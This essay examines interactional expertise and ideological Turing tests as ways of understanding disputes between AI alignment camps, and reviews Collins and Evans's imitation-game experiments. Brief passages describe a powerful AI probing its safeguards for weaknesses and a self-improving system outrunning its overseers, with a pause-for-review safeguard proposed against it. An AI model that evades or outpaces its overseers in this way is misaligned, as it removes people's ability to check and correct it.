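# Interactional expertise and ideological Turing tests between AI alignment camps

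## Two conversation tests and the dispute they are applied to

Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a specialist field, gained by talking with its practitioners without doing their work. The sociologist Harry Collins tests for it with an imitation game, in which a judge questions a real member of a group and a pretender and tries to tell them apart. The ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed in 2011, is similar. Someone who rejects a view tries to state it so well that people who hold it mistake the speaker for one of them.

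Both tests bear on a dispute over how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which researchers and commentators have argued about for some two decades. They have read much of the same material, yet some expect human extinction and others consider it a remote possibility. One proposed explanation is that the other side lacks an intuition that can't be conveyed by stating it. If that is right, more argument will do little, and it matters whether spending more time with the other side would do more.

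### The camps in late 2026

An alignment camp is a loose group of researchers or commentators who share assumptions about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and which work would help. One camp expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, to be lethal by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, state this view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another camp, well represented inside the AI companies, trusts iterative engineering, in which developers build a system, find and fix its faults, and apply the lessons to the next one. Its members can take the dangers seriously and still expect most failures to appear early, while they are small enough for developers to survive.

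Others think institutions will determine how quickly AI changes society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and objected to treating AI as something like a separate species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position that November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. In their medical example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so the useful question is how to make testing faster. They also treat alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences and call society's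 resilience the most neglected part.

Kapoor and colleagues group their rivals differently from how the rivals group themselves. They use "technological determinism" for the belief that superintelligence will overcome all such bottlenecks, and they attribute it to many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. This puts someone who expects extinction in the same group as someone who expects a century of progress in a few years. The label comes from an opponent, and the camps are loose and overlapping. An engineer can work on iterative fixes every day and still think catastrophe more likely than not, and someone who believes institutions adapt slowly can still worry about what happens once they have adapted.

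### A skill that advice does not convey

The claim about missing intuitions is easiest to examine in one worked-out case, the habit of seeing how a system fails, which Yudkowsky calls "security mindset." The term comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who recalled opening a toy ant farm and finding a card to post to the company, which would then mail the ants. While a friend was surprised that ants could come by post, Schneier noticed that anyone could use the card to have live ants sent to any address.

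Yudkowsky develops the idea in two fictional dialogues between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Coral describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and so has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, that is one in 10²³⁰⁰, and random testing at a billion inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An adversary who understands the program may go straight to one. Ordinary testing therefore reveals little about how a system behaves when something is searching for its weak points, and Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI could search the safeguards around it in the same way.

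Coral then gives the example of a file of passwords. A programmer with "ordinary paranoia" imagines a thief reading the file, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Hiding seven keys would add little, because an attacker who has found a way around the file system to reach two of them will probably reach the other five the same way. A programmer with security mindset doesn't assume the file will stay secret. They have the computer store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that it can recompute at every login but that nobody can practically turn back into the password. A thief who reads the whole file still can't log in unless a password was easy to guess. Coral describes this deeper skill as "defending against mistakes in your own assumptions", whereas ordinary paranoia defends against one imagined attack after another.

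Amber objects that this looks like a difference in cleverness, not a separate way of thinking. Coral partly concedes that the categories may not be distinct, but maintains that this quality of thought is hard to teach. She calls it "not entirely effable" and argues that the internet would be far more secure if a few maxims could produce it. Similarly, a listener can follow a mathematician's whole explanation of why one route to a proof looks promising without becoming a mathematician.

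The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), applies the argument to a company. Amber has invested in a project to build drones that buy and sell goods, and wants Coral to give its leader, Mr Topaz, a few tips. Coral puts the odds against a secure product at 1,000,000 to 1 and supposes that well-phrased tips might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which still leaves almost no chance of success. Appointing an adviser would not help much either, because Topaz would bargain down every expensive measure the adviser proposed. Coral finally agrees to go and "use verbal persuasion to turn him into Bruce Schneier", but does not expect to succeed.

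Yudkowsky wrote both parts of these conversations, so they state the claim without testing it. Coral's main outside evidence is the poor security of the internet, but that may reflect firms deciding that better security isn't worth its price, rather than a blind spot. A reader who had worked in fraud prevention made roughly this point in the comments under *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, saying that companies lose some money to fraud every year, take moderate precautions, and decline the elaborate ones that security experts want. Coral allows that fixing bugs as they appear is reasonable for software that cannot destroy anything important. Much of the dispute between Yudkowsky and the believers in iterative engineering is about whether advanced AI belongs in that class, and someone could get that wrong however strong their security mindset.

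In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral thinks that talent for security mindset varies and that practice helps a great deal. One professor set an exam that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students had to find a way to cheat. For the deeper skill, Coral suggests, with little confidence, writing down the factual assumptions on which a system's safety depends. "Nobody can guess the password" only expresses a hope, so Coral would replace it with two beliefs that someone can check: that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which means about 10¹⁵ equally likely possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The second belief depends on further assumptions, such as one attempt a second over 300,000 connections for a month, which comes to a little under a trillion. Schneier, whom the dialogue quotes, thinks cryptography is much easier to teach than the mindset,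 but some teachers try to teach the mindset anyway. In Carleton College's exercise *Practicing your security mindset*, students read Schneier and then post their own security observations from daily life, once before the midterm break and once after it.

A harder obstacle is Coral's fear that people without the deeper skill cannot tell who has it, and so cannot hire the right adviser. But another comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* describes a medical equipment company that made one of its own development managers head of security. The company let him hire consultants and sent him to training courses and hacker conferences. After some years he was fluent in hacker culture, could judge the consultants' work, and could hire real specialists. This is a single anonymous anecdote, but it describes long immersion among people who already have the skill, an option missing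 from Coral's choice between a few tips and a rare talent.

### Tacit knowledge and two kinds of expertise

Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans have terms for what that manager gained. Their book *Rethinking Expertise* bases its classification of expertise on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle or speak a native language. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialism, such as building an instrument, running a calculation or breaking into a system. Interactional expertise is fluency in the specialism's language, gained by talking with its practitioners rather than doing the work.

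The model case is Collins himself. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) recounts spending decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space-time from violent cosmic events. By the late 1990s he could hold technical conversations with them, although he had built no apparatus, done no calculations and helped write none of their papers. Reading alone would not have been enough, because specialists ignore some published papers that look no different from the rest to an outsider, and people learn which ones by spending time with the specialists.

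Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, separate practising from understanding a practice. Conversation will not teach someone to build a detector, but they think it can give an understanding good enough for technical judgement. They also conjecture that a person who has only the language could match a practitioner in any test that uses only language. If they are right, the argument that intuitions cannot be transmitted has a gap. Coral may be correct that maxims and warnings fail, but conversation might still work, because on this view ordinary shop talk carries much tacit knowledge that the speakers never state as a rule.

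### Turing's party game and Caplan's chat room

Both tests descend from a game that Alan Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator sits in a separate room from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the woman by asking them questions, ideally by teleprinter so that their voices don't reveal who is who. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Asked about the length of his hair, he might claim that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman gains her nothing because the man can say the same. Turing then replaced the man with a machine, and this version became the famous test of machine intelligence.

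Collins went back to the human version of the game, in which a man tries to pass as a woman. In Collins's reading, a man who passed would have shown interactional expertise in being a woman. One of Turing's rules suits this purpose. Players may boast of their strength or heroism as much as they like, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so the game tests talk and not practical ability. Turing's interrogator could be of either sex, but for his own trial Collins chose physicists as the questioner and judges, because they know what a fellow physicist would say.

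Caplan proposed a similar test in response to a fellow economist, Paul Krugman. Krugman had said in an interview that liberals can explain what a conservative would say, because they listen, while conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. (He offered this as personal experience, but one reader noticed that Caplan's quotation left that out.) Caplan replied on the economics site Econlib (2011) that Krugman had the facts wrong but had found a good standard. He argued that the ability to state an opposing view as clearly and persuasively as its proponents is a real sign of objectivity, and that anyone who claims this ability can be tested on it.

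Caplan, a libertarian, proposed to enter a chat room with five liberals who held doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on which of the six was not a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians with similar doctorates, before libertarian readers. A voter guessing at random would identify the impostor one time in six. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He attributed his advantage to education rather than open-mindedness, since a doctoral student in economics has to learn Keynesian arguments, while Krugman would have to learn libertarian ones in his spare time. One reader predicted that minorities in general would do well at such tests because the majority's talk surrounds them. Caplan also wanted intellectuals matched against intellectuals in the same field, not against entertainers.

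Concealing the writer's identity soon proved important. Within three days, a libertarian blogger had published an attempt at liberal arguments. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) reported that more readers thought the attempt had failed than succeeded, partly, the blogger wrote, because everyone knew a libertarian was speaking and was on guard. The choice of judges also matters. LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk has taken place, defines the test in terms of fooling "outside observers", but Caplan gave the vote to people who hold the view. As a reader of his post pointed out, a liberal posing as a conservative would probably fool other liberals more easily than conservatives.

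### Lacking a practice and lacking a belief

The two tests are similar, but Collins tests people who lack a practice and Caplan tests people who lack a belief. Collins tried to pass as someone whose work he had never done. Caplan and Krugman have both worked as economists for their whole careers, and each would have to pass as someone whose conclusions he rejects. The categories can overlap, since Collins's group later ran imitation games about religion, which involves both belief and practice. But the distinction makes a large difference to the remedy, because a person who lacks a practice may need years among those who have it, while a person who lacks a belief may already understand it completely.

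Alignment camps may differ in either way, and talk of missing intuitions tends to blur the two, as it does in the dialogue itself. Coral describes the inventor of a hopeless cipher who, when asked what might go wrong, can only suggest that a user might lose the password and be locked out of the data forever. Amber compares this to partisans who cannot pass an ideological Turing test, and Coral sees a "definite similarity" without being sure that the same mental ability is at work. But the inventor fails because he has never learned to attack a cipher, not because he disagrees with anyone about ciphers.

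The diagnosis is harder with AI. In an aside from the fiction in MIRI's first dialogue, Yudkowsky recalls discussing how to measure an AI system's self-improvement so that it would not run far ahead of its overseers overnight. The other person thought it unlikely that a system would gain power so fast. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess: the system should pause after a set amount of improvement, however quickly it got there, and wait for a programmer to check it. The other person may have been a novice who had never acquired the habit of designing systems that don't depend on such assumptions, or may have had the habit but disagreed with Yudkowsky about AI, judging this danger too remote to be worth the trouble.

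## Whether a practice can be understood through talk alone

Collins and Evans's theory depends on a difference between groups and individuals. A group's language grows out of what its members do, so tennis talk could not exist in a world without tennis players. But an individual can pick up the language by talking with its speakers for long enough, and Collins and Evans argue that an understanding of the practice comes with it. They call this the separation principle because it separates what language contributes to a way of life from what practice contributes.

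The principle revises an idea Collins took from the philosopher Peter Winch, who held in 1958 that a community's concepts and activities depend on each other. *Interactional Imogen* (Collins, 2020) retells Winch's example of the germ theory of disease. Surgeons' scrubbing before an operation makes no sense without the concept of a germ, and the concept would mean nothing among surgeons who still operated in dirty waistcoats. Collins accepts this for a society as a whole. But most people who know what a germ is have never scrubbed for an operation. They know because they live among people who take germs for granted.

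Collins and Evans use "understanding" to mean only what a person can show in conversation, by asking and answering questions. Their claim that talk can support technical judgements as good as a practitioner's is still ambitious.

The idea that a practice can be understood through talk alone is easier to believe if language is more than a stock of statements. *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004), Collins's first full account of interactional expertise, placed it between formal knowledge and bodily skill. Speaking fluently is itself a practice, which children learn without knowing how, much as they learn to walk. Adults who join a specialism pick up a good deal in the same way, from how specialists combine their words and from what they leave unsaid. Print loses much of this. In the early 1970s Collins studied scientists trying to copy a new kind of laser.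 They had detailed published instructions, but none got the laser to work without spending time with people who had already built one.

Collins's best argument for the theory is that specialists themselves depend on interactional expertise. A physicist in a large collaboration may be able to do only one or two of its many jobs, but must coordinate with colleagues who do the rest. Most of what each physicist understands about the project therefore comes from shared talk. On this view, someone who speaks the language but can do none of the jobs lacks perhaps only one skill that any given member has. Managers of big scientific projects and reviewers of grant applications are in a similar position, since they regularly judge work they couldn't do themselves.

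### Lions, chairs and Madeleine

Collins first published the principle in 1996, in a review of a book by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had argued since the 1960s that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. Both men used Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Dreyfus explained this by the lion's body. He thought a lion would have no concept of a chair because its knees don't bend as ours do. Collins thought we wouldn't understand the lion because nearly all its friends and acquaintances have lion bodies and lion interests. He argued that a cub that could converse and grew up among people would learn to talk about chairs as people do, "in spite of its funny legs".

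The human counterpart of the cub is Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth and could do almost nothing for herself. Yet according to Sacks she was completely fluent, and had learned from long conversations with the people who cared for her. The AI pioneer Douglas Lenat cited her against Dreyfus to argue that language does not require a normally working body. Collins agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but denied that her case supported the case for computers, because he thought nobody could bring up a computer in a society as her carers had done with her.

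Collins has since withdrawn part of both arguments. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes and never learn to speak, so human company can't be the whole explanation. In *Interactional Imogen* he attributes the difference to the brain, which evolved along with the typical body of the species. Madeleine had an unusual body but a human brain, which a lion lacks. This leaves the narrower claim that a sufficiently able person from any human group can in principle come to understand any other human group through long immersion in its talk. Collins thinks this holds even where two groups have concepts with no exact equivalents in each other's language. A person can be fluent in two languages without being able to translate everything between them.

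The argument relies heavily on the single case of Madeleine. Sacks wrote it up for a different purpose, and Collins and Evans call his account "not a reliable source" for theirs.

### A conjecture that is hard to test

The strongest form of the separation principle is what Collins and Evans call the strong interactional hypothesis, the idea that the language alone is enough to match a practitioner in any purely verbal test. They offer it as a bold conjecture in Karl Popper's sense, one worth stating because attempts to refute it will teach something, and they admit that it may be wrong. They didn't really believe it when they began testing blind people in 2007. They wanted to find the point at which it failed, and were surprised when it held up. They now think it needs some modification for people whose congenital conditions affected early brain development.

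The claim that a practice can be understood through talk alone is hard to prove or refute. If a subject fails a test, the experimenter has to show that the subject had every opportunity to learn the language, because too little exposure could also explain the failure. If a subject passes, the experimenter has to show that the subject learned only through talk, and hardly anyone spends years among specialists without also watching them work or helping them. Collins and Evans say that both conditions are rare and easy to forget.

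The first condition lets defenders of the hypothesis dismiss anyone's failure to understand a field by saying they should have stayed longer. Collins once immersed himself in the talk of physicists working on the theory of amorphous semiconductors and never came to understand their world. He attributes this to his own lack of capacity. He may be right, but that explanation would protect the hypothesis from counterevidence even if he were wrong.

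### An argument with the director of LIGO

In 2000 Collins had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves. Collins and Evans reprint part of the transcript to show how demanding real interactional expertise is. LIGO's detectors are interferometers, which send laser light down two long arms at right angles and look for tiny changes in the distance the light travels. Anything else that disturbs the light is noise. Barish was about to build machines with arms four kilometres long, at a cost of around $100 million, based on work with a 40-metre prototype. Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, thought the prototype had not yet taught the team enough about noise, and Collins put Spero's case to Barish.

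Barish's reply seemed decisive. The prototype could already detect displacements of about 10⁻¹⁹ metres. LIGO only had to keep noise down to the same level, because its arms would be a hundred times as long, which would improve its sensitivity by another factor of a hundred and bring it to its design figure of 10⁻²¹. He said an unknown source of noise might still make a difference of a factor of two, but nothing like a factor of 20.

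In notes he wrote for publication, Collins stops here and invites readers who have followed everything to work out what he said next. He remarks that if they can, perhaps he didn't need to spend so long with the physicists.

Collins asked whether the prototype had been "power-recycled" when it made these measurements. Power recycling returns escaping light to the instrument so that more of it circulates. Barish said no. Collins then asked why LIGO would need it if extra length was enough. Barish explained that a larger detector needs more light to overcome shot noise, the random flicker caused by light arriving as separate photons. So LIGO would run in an arrangement that had not been fully explored on the prototype, and Collins asked whether some noise might depend on the arrangement. "Of course", said Barish, but he called that technical noise, which he described as boring and hard work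 to remove, and which he considered different from fundamental noise. Collins answered that a previous director, Robbie Vogt, had reported unexpected noise whenever the arrangement changed, but Barish counted that as technical too.

Collins had found a real gap in an expert's argument without having worked on a detector and without the mathematics, which he believes matters less to physical judgement than people suppose. In a study summarised in Cardiff University's *Publications*, he asked physicists how deeply they had engaged with the mathematics in the last paper they read, and concluded that a field can leave much of the mathematics to some of its members.

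However, the exchange is weaker evidence than it first seems. Collins took the case from Spero and the point about changing arrangements from Vogt, so he was making skilful use of a disagreement among practitioners and might not have seen the problem unaided. He also didn't persuade Barish. In *Gravity's Shadow*, his 2004 book on the field, Collins wrote that Barish's judgement should stand, because Barish had to act on it and take responsibility for it, whereas "nothing turns on what I think". When Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and he and Evans now describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

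### Whether understanding needs a body

Dreyfus never accepted that talk could be enough to understand a practice. He held that people understand a skill by exercising it, and by Collins's account he had to maintain that no sports coach could be any good without having played at the highest level. Collins thought this absurd, since coaches, critics and managers plainly do their jobs without that experience.

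The philosopher Evan Selinger had a different objection, that Collins misunderstood embodiment. He and Mix made it in *On interactional expertise* (2004), and in a later four-part exchange with Collins and Dreyfus, Selinger challenged Collins to explain how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Madeleine's case did not answer this, because she could feel, hear and be moved about. Collins conceded that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but he pointed out that the body Selinger's argument needs is "still a vestigial thing", far short of what a tennis player or a surgeon uses. He wanted to study how, and how far, people can extrapolate from limited experience. Dreyfus thought each of them had a point but that Collins was still missing what bodily engagement adds to full understanding.

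Theresa Schilhab's work suggests a position between them. She asks how someone who had never felt the weight of a hammer on a thumb could understand hammering. Schilhab (2013) answers that people learning a specialist language draw on their own concrete experiences and re-enact them in imagination. If so, learners understand an unfamiliar practice through talk by recombining familiar ones, and talk should work less well the less the practice resembles anything they have done.

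Collins himself doubts that words can give anyone the experience of childbirth or torture. He avoids this difficulty by defining understanding as whatever enables a person to pass a well-designed imitation game. That makes his claim testable but settles part of the dispute by definition, because Dreyfus was talking about something he thought no conversation would reveal. In *Interactional Expertise and Embodiment* (2016), Collins argues that philosophers' interest in the body has distracted them from socialisation, without which nobody learns any language.

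### Standing next to the work

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who took his doctorate under Collins and Evans and later spent a year working with Dreyfus at Berkeley, based his objection on a field study of three interpreters. They had spent more than 30 years helping a Japanese steel company transfer its technology to a Brazilian one. They had to speak the language of steel-making in both Japanese and Portuguese, but they had also spent a lot of time beside the people making steel. In *Levels of immersion, tacit knowledge and expertise* (2013), Ribeiro accordingly graded immersion into three levels: talk alone, talk combined with being close enough to see the work, and doing the work. In a 2016 critique, Ribeiro and Lima argued that the type of immersion determines what a person comes to understand. They also charged that there was "not a single example" of interactional expertise acquired by talk alone;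 Collins, for instance, had visited all the detector sites.

Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, replied that Ribeiro had confused what is efficient with what is necessary. Sensible fieldworkers go where the experts are, which is usually at work, so learners nearly always see the practice whether or not they need to. Collins and Evans also doubted that seeing it teaches much. A visitor to a gravitational-wave site sees concrete tunnels, steel tubes and people in front of screens, but learns nothing about how the detector works from seeing them. Collins thought his visits were useful mainly because they gave him access to the people he needed to talk to.

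Collins did learn some physics from one visit. TAMA, a smaller interferometer in Tokyo, had unexplained noise, and many people blamed light scattering off the inside of its beam tubes. Collins's host told him this was wrong, because knocking or shaking a tube made no difference to the output. Later, when LIGO's project manager Gary Sanders repeated the scattered-light explanation at a conference in Kyoto, Collins described the shaking and convinced him it was wrong. Collins can't remember whether he shook the tube himself, but Sanders certainly hadn't, and the description was enough to change his mind. Sanders was already running a project full of beam tubes, though, so the story doesn't show how much the description would convey to someone who had never been near one.

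Ribeiro's complaint about the evidence is largely right. Collins and Evans agree that a pure case is very hard to find, and their closest example is their test of people blind since early childhood, who could discuss the flight of a tennis ball without having watched adult sport. But Ribeiro and Lima don't show that watching is necessary. The trainees in their study found it helpful to see their future workplace, but nobody tried giving them much more conversation instead.

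They had also argued that Madeleine had a richer life than the theory requires, since she was a daughter and a friend, had feelings, and took part in being fed and washed. Collins and Evans accepted this description for the sake of argument and asked where her opinions about other people's lives came from. She had not lived those lives, so conversation seems the most likely source.

### Where to set the bar

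Other critics think the concept is unclear. In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, Goddiksen (2014) finds it useful but inconsistent and vague. The complaint has some merit, since the definition has changed. In 2002 Collins and Evans defined interactional expertise as knowing enough to "interact interestingly" with specialists and carry out a sociological analysis. By 2007 they had settled on fluency in the specialists' language without the practice. In 2011 Collins decided that practitioners have it too, and reserved the term "special interactional experts" for people who have only the language.

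Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, admit that the definitions have multiplied, but they reject two of Goddiksen's suggestions. Goddiksen separates speaking a community's language from "imitational expertise", the ability to give answers that pass for an expert's, and allows that people might interact well with a community while attaching different meanings to its terms. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte reply that an interactional expert shares those meanings by definition. Goddiksen also thinks that students can gain a basic form of the expertise from courses or published papers, with little contact with working researchers. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte agree that beginners can make some progress that way, by learning tricks that someone could have written down and practising some skills alone until these become automatic.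 But members of a community also maintain a shared sense of which problems matter and which answers count, and people acquire that only by taking part in the community's life.

Martin Weinel studied a case that shows what can go wrong without interactional expertise. As president of South Africa, Thabo Mbeki read scientific papers on the toxicity of AZT and barred the public health service from using the drug to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies. A few maverick scientists supported him, while mainstream researchers accepted the evidence that the drug worked. In Weinel's view, Mbeki's reading led him to present the mavericks' claims as a serious contribution to the debate, with tragic consequences for tens of thousands of babies.

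Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, worry about the opposite error of excluding people who should have a hearing. Their example is the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research well enough to get some clinical trial requirements changed. They suspect that these activists would have failed an imitation game, because they stayed critical of the medical establishment and may not have talked like university-trained people. If outsiders are included because they see things differently, it seems perverse to judge them by how well they can hide it. Plaisance and Kennedy would return to the 2002 definition, while still expecting an interactional expert to know the key concepts and understand the expert community.

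Collins and Evans answer that they never required anyone to pass an actual game. A person who claims the expertise should be able to say whether they could pass one under ideal conditions, and if not, which questions would defeat them. Collins and Evans do set a minimum, and their test case is the parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism. Those parents had strong views and an enormous stake, and many people found them worth listening to, but they were not immersed in the relevant science and could not judge which papers on vaccine safety deserved attention. By contrast, a physicist would know without being told that colleagues ignored a 1996 paper in which Joseph Weber linked gamma-ray bursts to gravitational waves he claimed to have detected. Collins and Evans also ask how long a person has spent in the specialists' conversation, and whether a proposed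 definition would exclude anybody.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Plaisance and Kennedy ask who should take part in decisions, and it's reasonable to let people contribute before they are fluent. Collins and Evans's stricter standard is more useful for deciding whether someone understands a view they reject, since a critic can easily interest a group without understanding its view.

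### What the theory predicts for alignment camps

If Collins and Evans are right, a sceptic could learn how a MIRI researcher thinks without doing that researcher's technical work, and the researcher could learn, without training a model, why an engineer trusts iterative testing. Each would need long immersion in the other's everyday conversation. Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist after nearly a decade, while ordinary fieldworkers spend a year or two with the groups they study. The theory doesn't specify exactly how long would be enough here. Doing some of the other side's work would probably speed up the learning, as it does for fieldworkers.

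Occasional debate shouldn't be enough for interactional expertise. Debates are short, and participants state conclusions for an opponent or an audience, so they have little reason to voice the small judgements that colleagues exchange about which result is surprising or which paper to ignore. A good debate between camps might still teach participants enough to ask useful questions, though not enough to be fluent. *Developing a theoretical scaffolding for interactional competence* proposes this lesser grade of ability and describes humanities scholars who work alongside laboratory scientists for a time.

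Collins lists some conditions for immersion beyond the learner's ability and perseverance. The group has to talk about its practice, which soldiers seem reluctant to do about the front line, and it has to let outsiders listen. Alignment researchers argue at great length in public, but much of the shop talk inside AI companies is confidential. Someone who follows a camp only through its published posts is also closer to Mbeki, who read papers, than to Collins, who talked with physicists. Collins and Evans expect an outsider's command of a field's language to decay without continuing contact with people who do the work. A researcher who left a camp some years ago may therefore describe it less accurately than they think.

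People can understand each other and still disagree. The AIDS activists learned the doctors' language to challenge them, and Reyes-Galindo and Duarte note that leading experts on opposite sides of a scientific controversy often accuse each other of harming the field. Barish and Spero both worked on LIGO and still disagreed about whether it was ready to build. Many of the people who argue about AI risk may also understand each other and still disagree, having shared forums, conferences and sometimes employers for years. Where they do, more immersion should change little, because the disagreement didn't come from a lack of understanding.

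## Imitation game experiments

Collins and Evans have used the imitation game to look for interactional expertise since 2004. Most of the experiments compare pretenders who have heard a great deal of the other group's talk with pretenders who have heard little, because the theory predicts that only the first kind will pass.

### The protocol

*Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research* (Evans, Collins and colleagues, 2021) describes a "classic" game played by a judge, a non-pretender and a pretender. The judge and the non-pretender belong to the same group, and the non-pretender answers honestly, from experience. The pretender is from outside the group and answers as if they belonged to it. The players sit apart and exchange only typed messages.

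The judge makes up the questions and may ask about anything, but usually asks about things that members would know and outsiders wouldn't. Both respondents answer each question, and the judge sees the two answers together without knowing who wrote which. The judge then guesses which respondent is the pretender, gives a reason, and rates their confidence from 1 to 4. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) reports that most judges ask six to eight questions. The researchers can also send the finished transcript to further judges, who read it but can't ask questions.

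An experiment normally has two conditions, which Collins and Evans call "identify" and "chance", and the groups swap roles between them. In the identify condition, the pretenders have had little contact with the group they imitate, so the researchers expect the judges to catch them. In the chance condition, the pretenders have heard the judges' group talk all their lives, so the researchers expect the judges to do no better than guessing.

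A pretender's success on its own might only mean that the judge was bad at the game. Comparing different groups of pretenders reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because the judges change along with the pretenders. When blind judges question sighted pretenders and sighted judges question blind ones, for example, the results could also differ because one group of judges asks sharper questions.

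### The identification ratio

The judges' success is measured by a single number:

identification ratio = (right − wrong) ÷ (right + wrong + don't know)

Evans and colleagues count a guess as right or wrong only if the judge gave it a confidence of 3 or 4. They count a guess with a confidence of 1 or 2 as "don't know", whichever player the judge named. The ratio is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of judgements. It is 1 if every judge is confidently right and 0 if right and wrong guesses are equal in number. In lecture slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences, a chart for the experiments with blind people appears to show 12 net right guesses among 14 judgements in one condition and 7 among 56 in the other. These figures give ratios of 0.86 and 0.13, which match those on the slide.

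Some of the papers instead use a "pass rate", which is 1 minus the identification ratio, written as a percentage. The name is a little misleading. If no judge is unsure, a pass rate of 50% means that 75 judges in 100 were right and 25 were wrong, so the pretender fooled a quarter of them rather than half. Judges who guess at random produce a pass rate of about 100%, and the rate goes above 100% if more judges are wrong than right.

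If six of the ten judges reading a transcript confidently pick out the pretender, two confidently pick the wrong player and two are unsure, the identification ratio is (6 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.4, and the pass rate is 60%. If one of those six were confidently wrong instead, the ratio would fall to 0.2. Scoring each judgement as +1, −1 or 0 gives a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is therefore 0.8 ÷ √10, or about 0.25, and a rough 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 0.9, so ten judges can't distinguish a pretender who fools people completely from one whom nearly everybody catches. With 200 judgements in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 0.29 to 0.51.

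Even this calculation treats the judgements as independent. Ten judges who read the same transcript provide evidence about only one pretender, and another pretender from the same group might have done much better or worse.

*Who are you?* (2026) reports an experiment in which impersonators tried to pass as a particular person. Interrogators picked the real person in 17 of 30 games (57%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 73%). Thirty games were too few to tell whether they did better than chance. Interrogators who were right reported an average confidence of 86%, compared with 72% for those who were wrong. This gives some support to Collins and Evans's practice of setting hesitant guesses aside, although the interrogators who were wrong were still fairly confident.

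### Colour and pitch

Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and Martin Hall published the first results in 2006 in *Experiments with interactional expertise*. They studied colour-blindness and perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without a reference note.

In the colour game, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision in front of judges who had it. The slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences give an identification ratio of 0.05, so the judges did barely better than chance. When people with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind in front of colour-blind judges, the ratio was 0.33. In the pitch game, people without perfect pitch claimed to have it, and judges with perfect pitch identified most of them, with a ratio of 0.73. When people with perfect pitch pretended to lack it, the ratio was 0.00.

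Colour-blind people managed to pass as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch failed to pass as people who have it. Both groups lacked the ability they were trying to fake, so the colour-blind group's success suggests that understanding an ability doesn't require having it. Colour-blind people grow up hearing others discuss clothes, paint, traffic lights and ripe fruit, whereas most people hardly ever hear anyone talk about having perfect pitch. In an interview quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?*, Collins attributed the colour result to colour-blind people's lifelong immersion in the language of colour perceivers.

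He also called colour-blind people "indistinguishable" from colour perceivers, but the experiments used groups too small to support that claim and could easily have missed a modest difference. Most colour-blind people also see some colours, so they were not relying on talk alone. In the reversed game, a ratio of 0.33 means that people with normal vision did fairly well at passing as colour-blind, perhaps because some of the mistakes colour-blind people make are easy to guess.

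A reviewer in American Scientist called these experiments "rather strange" because they treat seeing colours as a form of contributory expertise. The objection is partly about terminology, but it also limits what the result can support, because people don't learn to see red through practice. Colour-blind people's success suggests that talk can make up for a missing sense in conversation, but it doesn't show that talk can make up for never having learned a craft.

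### Blind and sighted players

In a harder test of the theory, Collins and Evans asked people who had been blind from a very early age to pass as sighted, and sighted people to pass as blind. The theory predicted that the blind participants would do better, because blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people rarely talk with blind people.

Blind people were much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. Blind judges caught the sighted pretenders with an identification ratio of 0.86, while sighted judges facing blind pretenders managed only 0.13. Collins gives these identification ratios as "86%:13%" in favour of the blind, which makes them look like pass rates. The corresponding pass rates are 87% for blind people posing as sighted and 14% for sighted people posing as blind.

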